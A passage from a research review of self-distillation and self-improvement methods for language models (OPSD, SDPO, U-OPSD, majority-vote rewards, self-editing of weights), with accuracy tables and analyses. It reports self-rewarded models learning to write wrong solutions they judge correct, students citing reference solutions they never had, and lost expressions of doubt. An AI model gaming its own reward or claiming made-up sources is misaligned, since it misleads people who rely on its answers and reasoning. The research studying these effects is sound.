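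Another approach still shows the teacher the solution but adjusts its internal activations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, found that students trained with OPSD sometimes cite a reference solution they don't have. They adjusted the activations to suppress such references and to encourage the teacher to reconsider uncertain steps. Their students were more accurate on AIME and HMMT than students trained with plain OPSD.

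*Purified OPSD*, a variant that Qiu and Agarwal tested, provides the best evidence that a student can gain from the solution itself. It reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model's predictions from the problem. Qiu and Agarwal ran it with thinking mode on for both roles, so a teacher without the solution would have had nothing to teach. After 100 steps, the three Qwen3 models scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting level with Purified OPSD and 1.9 to 3.6 points below it with standard OPSD. A seven-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 55.8% before training, 58.5% after training with the purified target and 52.4% with the unpurified one.

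### Existing ability and new ability

Most of OPSD's large gains seem to come from the model learning to use in one mode an ability it already shows in another. They appear with thinking mode off, come with longer answers, and leave the student scoring no higher than the untrained model does with thinking on. For a model whose thinking mode can be switched on, the practical benefit is small, because the longer answers also use up most of the computation saved by leaving it off.

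Models without a thinking mode to switch on have more to gain, but they may be less able to teach themselves. Adhinarta and colleagues trained one such model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. It gained 3.6 points with itself as the teacher and 13.8 with Olmo-3-7B-Think, a separate model that had already been trained to reason at length.

In Ichihara and colleagues' runs, OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on all three competitions. The share of problems it solved at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12) rose slightly on one competition and fell on the other two. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but there was no sign that it could solve more problems.

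Qiu and Agarwal looked for new ability more directly by training on questions that a model had failed in 16 out of 16 attempts with thinking mode off. After about 16 passes through these questions, the students still answered them correctly only 3% to 7% of the time with thinking off, compared with 62% to 78% with thinking on. The training sets were so small that they allowed at most about 30 updates, so longer training might do better. But these questions were hard only with thinking off. A convincing test of new ability would train on questions that the untrained model repeatedly fails with thinking on, then test the student on similar questions it had not seen.

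The gains from purified OPSD come closest to such a demonstration, since thinking mode was on throughout and the competitions were new to the student. But they are less than two points on the Qwen3 models and could still reflect greater reliability. On present evidence, a self-teacher with a reference solution mostly elicits reasoning that the model has already learned and adds little, if any, new mathematical ability.

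## Measurements of expressed uncertainty and self-correction

He et al. suggested that students reason less when they imitate a teacher with a solution in its prompt. Other researchers have tested this idea by counting words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which models often write before rechecking a step. A student trained by a teacher that is given the answer tends to write fewer of these words and often becomes less accurate on difficult mathematics.

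### How a teacher with the answer discourages checking

Suppose a student model has just made an error in a long calculation. It is uncertain about its last step, so it gives "wait" some probability as the next word. The self-teacher scores the same position with the solution in its prompt. Text written with access to a solution usually continues directly to the answer, so the self-teacher gives "wait" a lower probability. The log-ratio of the self-teacher's probability to the student's is therefore negative, and training makes the student less likely to write "wait" at such points. In use, the student still makes errors but stops to check for them less often.

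The optimal teacher described earlier would make "wait" more likely wherever checking the work raises the student's chance of success, but a real self-teacher's probabilities depend on how text usually continues when the solution is already known.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) shows the effect on single words. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote the text, and the teacher, the larger Qwen3-8B, scored it with and without answer information. In a rollout that ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". With the answer information, the teacher gave "wait" about 1/140 of the student's probability (a log-ratio of −4.97). In a rollout that reached the right answer, it gave one "but" about 1/330,000 of the student's probability (a log-ratio of −12.70). When given only the problem, the teacher generally favoured such words.

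One answer reported by Kim and colleagues contains an unchecked mistake. The question, from AIME 2024, asks how many ways there are to put a digit in each cell of a grid with two rows and three columns so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. A model trained with SDPO correctly worked out that the top row adds up to 8 and that each column's two digits add up to 9. It then wrote that "for each of the three pairs, there are 10 possibilities", multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000.

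In that last step it dropped the condition on the top row. A grid of zeros above nines would have exposed the mistake, because its columns are 09, 09 and 09, which add up to only 27. The same model trained with GRPO kept the condition and found the right answer, 45. It also wrote "Wait, let me check if there are constraints I missed" and tried several grids. But it had found the condition before then, so this pair of answers doesn't prove that the extra checking made the difference.

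### Changing how much the prompt gives away

The model in that example was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Distill-7B), which learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's larger R1 model. Kim and colleagues gave it 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only sometimes, and varied how much help the prompt contained. They counted how often it used any of ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

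| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt per answer | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The solution's final write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote while seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution in view, the model wrote about a seventh as much text and a twentieth as many words of doubt, which is sensible while the solution is available. To test what happens to a student that learns this style, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without help and another on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. Training on the unaided answers lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the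 guided answers lowered it to 20.2%, and lowered accuracy on MATH500, an easier benchmark, from 92.2% to 65.5%.

Every training answer was correct, so correctness alone doesn't make an answer good to learn from. But the guided answers were also about a sixth as long and may have left out useful steps as well as expressions of doubt.

A companion experiment removed the solution altogether. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, told each model to proceed without expressing uncertainty, then trained it on 800 of its own correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell for all five models:

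| Model | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
| R1-Distill-7B | 15 of 30 (50.0%) | 9 of 30 (30.0%) |
| R1-Distill-32B | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 13 of 30 (43.3%) |

Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by two problems, which could be chance. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell by 11, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

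The same researchers also cut off wrong answers from two base models partway through, inserted an expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the answers then became right. When answers were cut at 90% of their length, the models almost never corrected them without a remark. The remark doesn't identify the mistake, so these models can sometimes find one themselves when prompted to check. The test used only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the same remark would make a right answer wrong.

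Kim and colleagues penalised words of doubt in a GRPO run, even in correct rollouts. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, as with SDPO, though by less. This is the most direct evidence that losing those words causes harm.

### Why a narrow test can hide the damage

Kim and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B with SDPO on about 14,000 varied mathematics problems, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% relative to its starting value. Training with GRPO instead raised accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. With thinking mode on, SDPO reduced accuracy by 12% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B, again in relative terms. Answers contained an average of 21 expressions of uncertainty before training, 24 after GRPO and 9 after SDPO, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

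Lowering SDPO's learning rate to GRPO's level slowed the damage but didn't prevent it. This makes it less likely that SDPO's higher learning rate fully explains the losses Adhinarta and colleagues found in other subjects.

Kim and colleagues then varied the number of training problems from one to 512, using Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off. With 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores while making answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter answers began to hold even its training score below GRPO's. On competition problems outside the training set, SDPO lowered scores most when it trained on the fewest problems, and the model still scored below the original even after training on the full set.

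A student trained on a few kinds of problem can learn a routine for each, which leaves it little to be uncertain about. If the test contains the same kinds, its score rises and doesn't reveal that the student checks its work less. SDPO's chemistry experiment, for example, drew its training and test questions from the same six types. Training on a small set also repeats each question more often, so the effects of memorisation and reduced checking are hard to separate.

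### Fewer forks in the reasoning

Kaur and colleagues trained five thinking models with OPSD, four from the Qwen3 family and one Olmo model, and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. They trained each model three times, and all 15 runs ended below the starting score. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest relative drop in the main runs, 17%, with its average accuracy falling from 37.2% to 30.8%. The Olmo model lost only 0.8 points, which could be chance. It gained 1.6 points when trained on problems from Countdown, a number puzzle, so OPSD doesn't always lower accuracy.

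The performance loss depended on the token limit. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. At 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, where thinking models normally do best, the trained models matched the originals or fell behind. The loss also grew with the amount of privileged context. Training with a teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm than training with one that saw the full solution, which shortened responses to about 80% of their original length.

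To look for a cause, the researchers counted *forks*, positions where several plausible continuations could lead to different lines of reasoning. They defined a fork as a position where the teacher's most likely token has a probability below 0.25, and a *lock* as one where it is above 0.65. On text from a thinking model, adding the full solution to the teacher's prompt cut the median share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5% and raised the share of locks from 69% to 77%. On text from an instruction-tuned model, which doesn't think at length, the shares stayed near 6% and 78%. This may explain why OPSD helps instruction-tuned models more reliably.

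The full-solution measurements covered at most the first 1,536 tokens of each text, compared with 3,072 for the others, so part of the drop may come from measuring a different portion of the reasoning. The instruction-tuned model was measured with the same limits and showed almost no change, so this difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The trained students also wrote fewer words of doubt, but mostly because their answers were shorter. Words that signal backtracking fell from 124 to 101 per answer, but only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues found that OPSD cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 59.4% to 52.5% even though its hesitations rose slightly, from 13.7 to 13.9 per 1,000 tokens. The frequency of such words is therefore a poor measure of how well a model checks its work. Kaur and colleagues say that their measurements don't establish what caused the losses.

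### The effect of privilege and the effect of self-teaching

In OPSD, the teacher sees a solution and is no stronger than the student. Either could do harm, so Kaur and colleagues separated the two by also training Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher. The table gives the student's average accuracy on the three competitions.

| Teacher | Sees only the problem | Also sees the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B itself | 37.2% | 30.8% |
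| Qwen3-8B | 39.2% | 35.0% |

The top-left score is that of the untrained model, because a model that teaches itself without the solution has nothing to learn. Showing the teacher the solution lowered the score by 6.4 points when the model taught itself and by 4.2 points when the larger model taught it. The 95% interval for the 4.2-point drop runs from 1.9 to 6.5 points, but it doesn't cover variation between training runs. He et al. found a similar but smaller drop with a four-billion-parameter teacher.

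Most of the harm therefore comes from showing the teacher the solution. Using a larger teacher offsets some of this harm, but a larger teacher works better still without the solution. Showing the teacher the solution also reduced the share of doubt words in the student's text from 1.07% to 0.85% of tokens, although the teacher was a different model from the student.

Showing the larger teacher the solutions made the student less reliable but did not noticeably reduce the number of problems it could solve. Out of 90 problems, the student solved 62 at least once in 16 attempts when its teacher had seen only the problems, and 61 when the teacher had also seen the solutions.

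### When shorter answers are better

Hübotter and colleagues saw the same shortening and counted it as an improvement, because SDPO's answers in science and tool use were somewhat more accurate than GRPO's as well as less than a third as long. For Olmo3 in chemistry, SDPO's answers were 11 times shorter than GRPO's.

The paper's example is a multiple-choice question about how a molecule divides between octanol and water. The model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 instances of "Wait", repeated one calculation four times and chose the wrong option. The model trained with SDPO chose the right one in 764 tokens. The long answer repeated a doubt that the model had no way to resolve, so cutting those doubts lost nothing. The short answer also contains little derivation. It states that values for such molecules typically fall between 2.0 and 3.0 and picks the option in that range.

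Even good reasoning contains many unnecessary doubts. In their companion paper, Kim and colleagues studied corrections that reasoning models began when no error was visible. On average, only 24% of these corrections came when the reasoning had actually gone wrong. A model can drop many of the others without harm, which saves computing time.

Shorter answers help when new questions resemble the training questions, when the model's checks only repeat earlier work, or when a tight token limit would cut off longer answers, but they hurt when the problem is unfamiliar and the model has room to find its own mistakes. Qwen3-8B showed both effects after SDPO training with thinking mode off. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023, an easier competition, with answers about half as long, but fell from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024.

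### Repairs to the training signal

The simplest fix is to ask the teacher to express more doubt. When Kim and colleagues did this, R1-Distill-7B with the solution in its prompt wrote 31 words of doubt per answer, up from 9. This was still far below the 183 it wrote without the solution. Training with the new prompt helped slightly, but most of the loss remained. In a similar test by Chen and colleagues, the extra instructions made the student worse than ordinary OPSD did.

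Other repairs change the target. Purified OPSD reduces the solution's influence with a *contrastive* target, which subtracts the log-probabilities the teacher gives when given only the solution from those it gives when given both the problem and the solution. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own method, which steers the teacher's internal activations. They took the average activations just before sentences that begin with words like "wait" or "maybe", and subtracted the average before other sentences. Adding the difference to the teacher's activations raises the probability it gives to reconsidering. They also found a direction in the activations for phrases such as "the provided solution" and subtracted it. The table shows average accuracy on three competitions.

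| Model | Before training | OPSD | Purified OPSD | Steered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4% | 52.5% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 66.1% |
| Olmo-7B | 63.9% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 63.3% |

Random directions of the same size gave no consistent benefit, so the choice of direction matters. But both repairs mostly undo damage that OPSD caused. The best gain over the untrained model is 1.7 points, measured with four answers to each of 90 problems.

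*Position weighting* keeps the teacher's target but applies it only at some tokens, or weights those tokens more heavily. Kaur and colleagues report that a later version of OPSD turns off the training signal on words of deliberation to keep training stable, but they give no figures for its effect on accuracy. They tested a related idea with the larger teacher that saw only the problem. Training only on words of doubt brought Qwen3-1.7B to 38.5%, no better than the 38.6% it reached when trained on an equal share of random tokens.

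Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, looked for better grounds on which to choose. At points where an answer could branch, they had small Qwen3 models complete it many times from each possible next token and recorded how often each led to a right answer. This gives the direction in which the student's probabilities ought to move at that point:

gradient for token j = p(j) · [S(j) − S̄]

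Here p(j) is the student's probability for the token, S(j) is the success rate after it and S̄ is the student's average success rate at that point. On reading comprehension and general knowledge questions, the average cosine between this direction and the one from distillation ranged from 0.001 to 0.012 in right answers and from 0.028 to 0.058 in wrong ones.

The teacher's guidance is more useful when the student is failing, which supports concentrating on failed rollouts. Even on those rollouts, most of the guidance is largely unrelated to success. The size of the disagreement between teacher and student barely predicted whether the guidance was useful, with correlations below 0.05, so simply giving more weight to large disagreements is unlikely to work. A teacher that saw a wrong solution beside a correct one gave worse guidance on the simpler tasks, but it gave the best guidance of any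 self-teacher in a few case studies on AIME 2025. The researchers measured the guidance before training and have not shown that weighting it by these measurements produces a better student.

A reward can also determine whether each update makes a token more or less likely, with the self-teacher determining only the size of the update, as in *Self-Distilled RLVR* and VASPO. Under VASPO's rule, the "but" that scored −12.70 would normally still become more likely because it was part of a correct rollout. VASPO scored about two points higher than PPO in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

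### What readers of the reasoning might lose

People sometimes read a model's reasoning to check its answer, and a "maybe" can show them where to look. In the grid problem, nothing in the text marks the step where the SDPO model went wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that this kind of training may lead to "incorrect answers with unwarranted confidence". However, words of doubt are an imprecise guide to errors, since most unprompted doubts concern sound reasoning. A reader can also get through 764 tokens much faster than 5,549.

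Made-up sources could mislead a reader more directly, because someone who believes that a step comes from a reference solution has less reason to check it. Chen and colleagues found phrases such as "the reference solution" in 14% of Qwen3-4B's answers before OPSD and 67% afterwards, although the student had no such solution. Their list of phrases also includes harmless ones like "in the example", which may account for much of the 14%.

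Self-distillation may also affect automatic checks that use the model's probabilities instead of its words. After SDPO, the average entropy of R1-Distill-7B's next-token predictions fell from 0.378 to 0.248, so the model became more certain in its predictions as well as its wording, while its accuracy on hard problems dropped. Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off showed no such change.

Kim et al., Kaur et al. and Chen et al. did not have people check the reasoning, so the effect on human readers is plausible but untested. To test it directly, researchers could give people wrong answers that the same model produced before and after self-distillation, and compare how many of the mistakes they find in each set.

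## Training with no outside answers

OPSD needs a written solution for every problem, and SDPO needs a program that can run or mark the student's answers. Researchers have also trained models with neither, using only a list of questions and the model itself. Several of these models improved, in one case as much as models trained with real solutions, but nearly all of the gains come from a single round of training.

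### What comes from outside

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses "self" to mean only that nobody has to step in once the loop is running. The loop may still contain a stronger teacher or a separate judge. The table instead ranks setups by how much outside information the loop receives about each question, from most to least.

| What comes from outside | Example | What the model must work out |
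|---|---|---|
| A written solution | OPSD | How to get there without it |
| The result of running its code | SDPO on programming | How to repair the program |
| A mark, right or wrong | GRPO | Which steps earned the mark |
| Only the question | The model's own votes, critiques or samples | Whether the answer is right at all |

Even in the last row, people choose the questions and the training settings, and they usually decide when to stop training by checking the model's results on a test with known answers.

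*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) separates rewards based on a model's own confidence, or on agreement among its answers, from rewards based on outside text or computation. A compiler, for example, checks a strong model's programs as reliably as a weak model's. But a model's confidence changes with every update, so training can raise it without improving the answers.

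### Why a model can gain from itself

A model that trains only on its own output can't acquire facts that were absent from its weights and its questions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gains as a matter of computation. A model may contain knowledge that it can't easily use when it writes, and training can make that knowledge easier to reach. They call this *sharpening*, and define a sharpened model as one that approximately gives

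ŷ(x) = the answer y with the highest r(y | x)

where r is a score that the original model computes for itself. It can be a verdict on the answer or simply the log-probability of the whole text.

A model that picks the most likely token at each step can miss its most probable answer. Suppose it starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it splits evenly between two continuations, and after B it always continues the same way. Picking the most likely token at each step gives an answer with a probability of 0.30, but the answer that starts with B has a probability of 0.40. When answers are thousands of tokens long, no program can search all of them, but the model can quickly compute the probability of any answer it is given. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model rated most probable. Across seven models and six tasks,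 this often beat picking the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers then preserved some of the gain without the repeated sampling.

Sharpening helps only when the answers a model rates highly are in fact better. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the *generation-verification gap*:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

Here f writes the answers, g judges them and J is accuracy. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If 40 of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts 30 of those and 20 of the wrong ones, then 60% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all answers, so the gap is 20 points. If it accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap is zero and the model can learn nothing from its verdicts.

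Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models released in 2023 and 2024. In mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any method of judging answers. Larger models did, and their gap as a share of the remaining errors grew with the computing power used in pretraining. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2-72B was right in 8.8% of its attempts and had a gap of 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap, even though a finished Sudoku is easy to check in principle.

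In a newer test, He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on the number puzzle Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. They rewarded the models according to the models' own verdicts on their solutions. About 200 steps in, the verdicts became less accurate as the models learned to write wrong solutions that they judged correct. The verdicts then became more accurate again, and the models' true accuracy on the puzzle kept rising. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just above 60% accuracy to over 80%. The base version improved with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, so whether a model can judge itself may depend on the prompt's wording.

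### How votes strengthen errors

A majority vote over the model's own answers is a simpler kind of judgement. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model takes nine independent votes. If it is right 55% of the time on this question, the majority is right 62% of the time. If it is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 38% of the time. A model with equal numbers of both kinds of question gains nothing overall, since its average is 50% before the vote and 50% after. (With many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as the wrong answers are scattered.)

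He, Zuo and colleagues analyse reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the majority answer, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. Each round can multiply the odds of the majority answer by up to e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer at 55% can rise to 77%, 90% and 96% in three rounds. If that answer is wrong and the right one has the remaining 45%, the right one falls to 4%. As long as the majority answer stays the same, the model approaches certainty about it.

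The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it did as well as a copy trained on the true answers, but later its accuracy fell while its agreement with itself kept rising. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five rewards of this kind. One that multiplied token probabilities led to very short answers, while those based on entropy led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

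They also trained on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three, and on the other 22 it became more confident in the answer it already had. Scores on two competitions rose even when they trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. Training sets of up to 128 problems didn't cause a collapse, while sets of 512 or more did. The researchers think a small set changes the model only locally. Some early gains from such training may also come from learning the expected answer format, which would help on any problem.

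### Self-distillation from the model's own votes

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (August 2026) uses the vote as context for a self-teacher instead of as a reward. The method, U-OPSD, works like this:

1. The student writes eight rollouts on a problem.
2. A program counts their final answers. The most common answer must have at least half of all eight votes, or the method skips the problem.
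3. The longest rollout with that answer becomes the *pseudo-solution*, which the self-teacher sees in place of a reference solution.
4. The student trains only on rollouts that reached a different answer. If there are none, the method skips the problem.

If five of eight rollouts end in 12, two end in 15 and one runs out of tokens, 12 passes the vote with 62.5%. The self-teacher is given the longest rollout ending in 12 and scores text from a rollout ending in 15. The unfinished rollout counts only in the vote, where it lowers the share for 12.

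The researchers used 30,000 OpenThoughts problems without their solutions and kept most of OPSD's settings, including its clipped forward KL and frozen teacher. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025, MATH500 and AMC 2023. TTRL is reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward.

| Model and mode | Before | GRPO | OPSD | TTRL | U-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 41.0 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 41.8 | 49.5 |
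| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 43.6 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 43.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 74.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 76.1 | 76.9 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 67.0 | – | 67.1 | – | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 75.8 | – | 76.3 | – | 77.5 |

U-OPSD matched or beat OPSD in every row of the results table without using a reference solution. The same votes helped much less when used as a reward.

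The votes were also fairly accurate. In a check on 64 training problems, 94% passed the threshold, and 86.7% of the winning answers matched the reference. Fewer than one in ten finished rollouts disagreed with the majority, so the method mostly trained on occasional mistakes in problems the model could already solve.

Further runs on Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, varied one part of the method at a time. When the self-teacher was given only the winning answer instead of a full rollout, the student scored lower than before training. Lowering the agreement threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the average score from 57.1% to 58.6%, while raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced the average to 44.4%. With eight rollouts, a threshold of 0.9 requires all of them to agree, which leaves no disagreeing rollout to train on, so the score should stay near the starting 43.6%.

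The form of the loss mattered as much as the context. Jensen–Shannon divergence gave 43.3% and a loss on sampled tokens alone gave 43.5%, neither better than no training. With reverse KL, answers grew longer until they repeated a phrase up to the token limit.

These controls don't show that the student learned from the pseudo-solutions' content, because the study has no run in which the teacher sees a solution to another problem. The gains could instead come from clipping in the thinking-off rows and, in the thinking-on rows, from a teacher that used thinking mode in training while the student did not. The same causes have been suggested for OPSD's gains. Adhinarta and colleagues also found that a reference solution barely changes the self-teacher, though Shrestha and Tessier measured a larger effect. If the effect is that small, replacing the reference solution with a model-written one would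 be expected to make little difference.

The margins are also uncertain. Each score is the best of several checkpoints, and the researchers did not repeat runs with different seeds. With the default settings, Qwen3-8B scored 54.3% in the main comparison and 57.1% in the further runs. That 2.8-point difference is larger than the method's 2.3-point lead over OPSD. As with OPSD, the gains that matter most in practice are those with thinking on, which here are between 1.9 and 2.2 points.

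### Raw samples and critiques

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) also trained without a vote in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without running the code, removing only empty answers and one-line stubs. This is self-distillation in a looser sense, because the model has no privileged context when it writes the solutions.

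All six models tested improved on LiveCodeBench version 6. Qwen3-30B-Instruct had the largest gain, from 42.4% to 55.3%, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking the smallest, from 66.1% to 68.2%. On hard problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so it didn't merely become more consistent on problems it usually solved. The models were tested on different problems from the ones they trained on, whereas SDPO's programming trial used the same problems for both.

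It is odd that this works, because, as *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out, training on exact samples from a model's own distribution has an expected gradient of zero. The gain has to come from how the samples differ from that distribution. Zhang, Bai and colleagues created this difference by changing the *temperature*, which controls how even the probabilities are, and by using *truncation*, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling.

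Suppose that at one point in a program only one token is right. The model gives it a probability of 0.90 and gives ten wrong tokens 0.01 each. At another point there are three good ways to continue, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.16, and four bad ones at 0.01 each. Truncation that removes every token below 0.02 raises the right token at the first point to 1.00 and barely changes the good options at the second, which become 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17. Halving the temperature also raises the right token to almost 1.00, but it changes the good options at the second point to 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07, so the model tries the third approach less often. A model trained on truncated samples can keep its variety where several approaches work and make fewer mistakes where only one does.

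To test whether the training was necessary, the researchers varied the sampling settings, mainly the temperature, of Qwen3-30B-Instruct before this training. Its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The size of the gain from training depends on details, and the best run in a separate search over settings reached 49.7%. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on a model's raw output can also make it worse, and that keeping only answers that pass the model's own strict checks brings further gains in several subjects.

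A critique can contain more information than a yes or no. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses such critiques to train an image generator. If the prompt asks for two red cups and the picture has three, a critic notes the mistake and writes a revised prompt that stresses "exactly two". The self-teacher, an averaged copy of the generator, is given the revised prompt, and the student, which works from the original, learns to match it at each step of turning noise into a picture.

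Qwen-Image-2512 scored 0.747 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their descriptions. Its score rose to 0.808 with a critic from the same Qwen family and to 0.882 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the critic. The better critic more than doubled the gain, as expected from the generation-verification gap. Even the Qwen critic was a separate, fixed model, so this is self-critique only in a loose sense.

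The Qwen critic's feedback slightly lowered the main scores on a harder version of the test and on rendering text. Scores on both rose when the researchers used only the revised prompts that led to a picture the critic accepted. On prompts the original model already handled well, scores fell by one to four points out of 100.

### When the context stops changing anything

Self-distillation stops when the context no longer changes the model's predictions, because the student and self-teacher then agree and the loss is zero. If the teacher is frozen, its predictions are a fixed target that the student can at best match. *The Teacher Is Already Inside* (2026) relies on such a target to train models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Its teacher extrapolates from those passes and gets no extra context.

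If the teacher is updated to match the student, the point where training stops also moves. Suppose the context raises the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 0.8, and the student learns this and becomes the next teacher. If the context multiplies the odds by the same factor each time, the next two rounds give 0.91 and 0.97. Training ends near certainty, where no context can add much. That certainty may be justified if the context contains new evidence, such as a test result. But if it contains only the model's own earlier answer, the model becomes more confident without learning whether that answer is right. U-OPSD has nothing left to train on when all eight rollouts agree, even on a wrong answer.

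The predictions can also stop changing because the model has learned to ignore the context. The loss is zero in that case too, but the model can no longer use context to produce better predictions to train on.

### Loss of variety

The best-known danger of training on generated text is *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains it with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is a 73% chance that at least one face never comes up. If you then make a new die whose probabilities match the results, any missing face has zero probability on that die and on every later die made the same way. Language models lose rare words and ideas in a similar way. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes an early stage of collapse, in which errors build up, and a late stage, in which rare events disappear for good.

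These results apply most directly to models that train only on generated data round after round. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), training loops that mix in human data can remain stable if the share of generated data stays below a limit that depends on the task. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work arguing that the original result rests on strong assumptions and that the damage may be milder in realistic training.

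Self-distillation differs from the die because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for many tokens at each position, so a token doesn't vanish just because it wasn't sampled. But a teacher can still concentrate its probabilities, and a student that copies it will do the same. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* studied recursive training and found that the model's confidence changed far more than its knowledge. Most of the change in confidence came from fitting each generated answer twice, and the rest came from truncated sampling. Truncation helped Apple's models in one round of training, but it could therefore make a model overconfident after many rounds.

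Song and colleagues found that models' answers became less varied when the models repeatedly trained on answers they had judged correct. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, rose for small k and fell for large k, perhaps because the models rejected answers that were rare but right.

### Models that edit their own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Qwen3.5-27B changed its own weights without any training step. The model received graded answers to practice problems, tools for reading and changing its weights, and a limited number of test runs. Its best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of one type. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points, and fewer answers ran out of tokens. Before the edit, the model had often found the result but failed to stop writing.

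This study belongs in the third row of the table of outside information, above voting, because it uses grades. It isn't recursive, since each session started from the original weights. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit. A nine-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. In *Self-WSP* (2026), self-editing raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 11.8% to 61.0%, and one edit that changed only 32 numbers reached 59.9%. Such jumps suggest that the model already had most of the ability.

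In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) made the loop recursive. In each of five generations, the current version of Qwen3.8-27B proposed eight edits, and a program graded them on 500 hidden problems. If the best edit improved accuracy, it became part of the model that proposed the next eight. Accuracy on those problems rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points in the first four generations and did not change in the fifth. It could not fall under this rule, and the best of eight edits will often show a small gain by luck. On 500 separate test problems, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.8% over the five generations.

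### Repeated rounds

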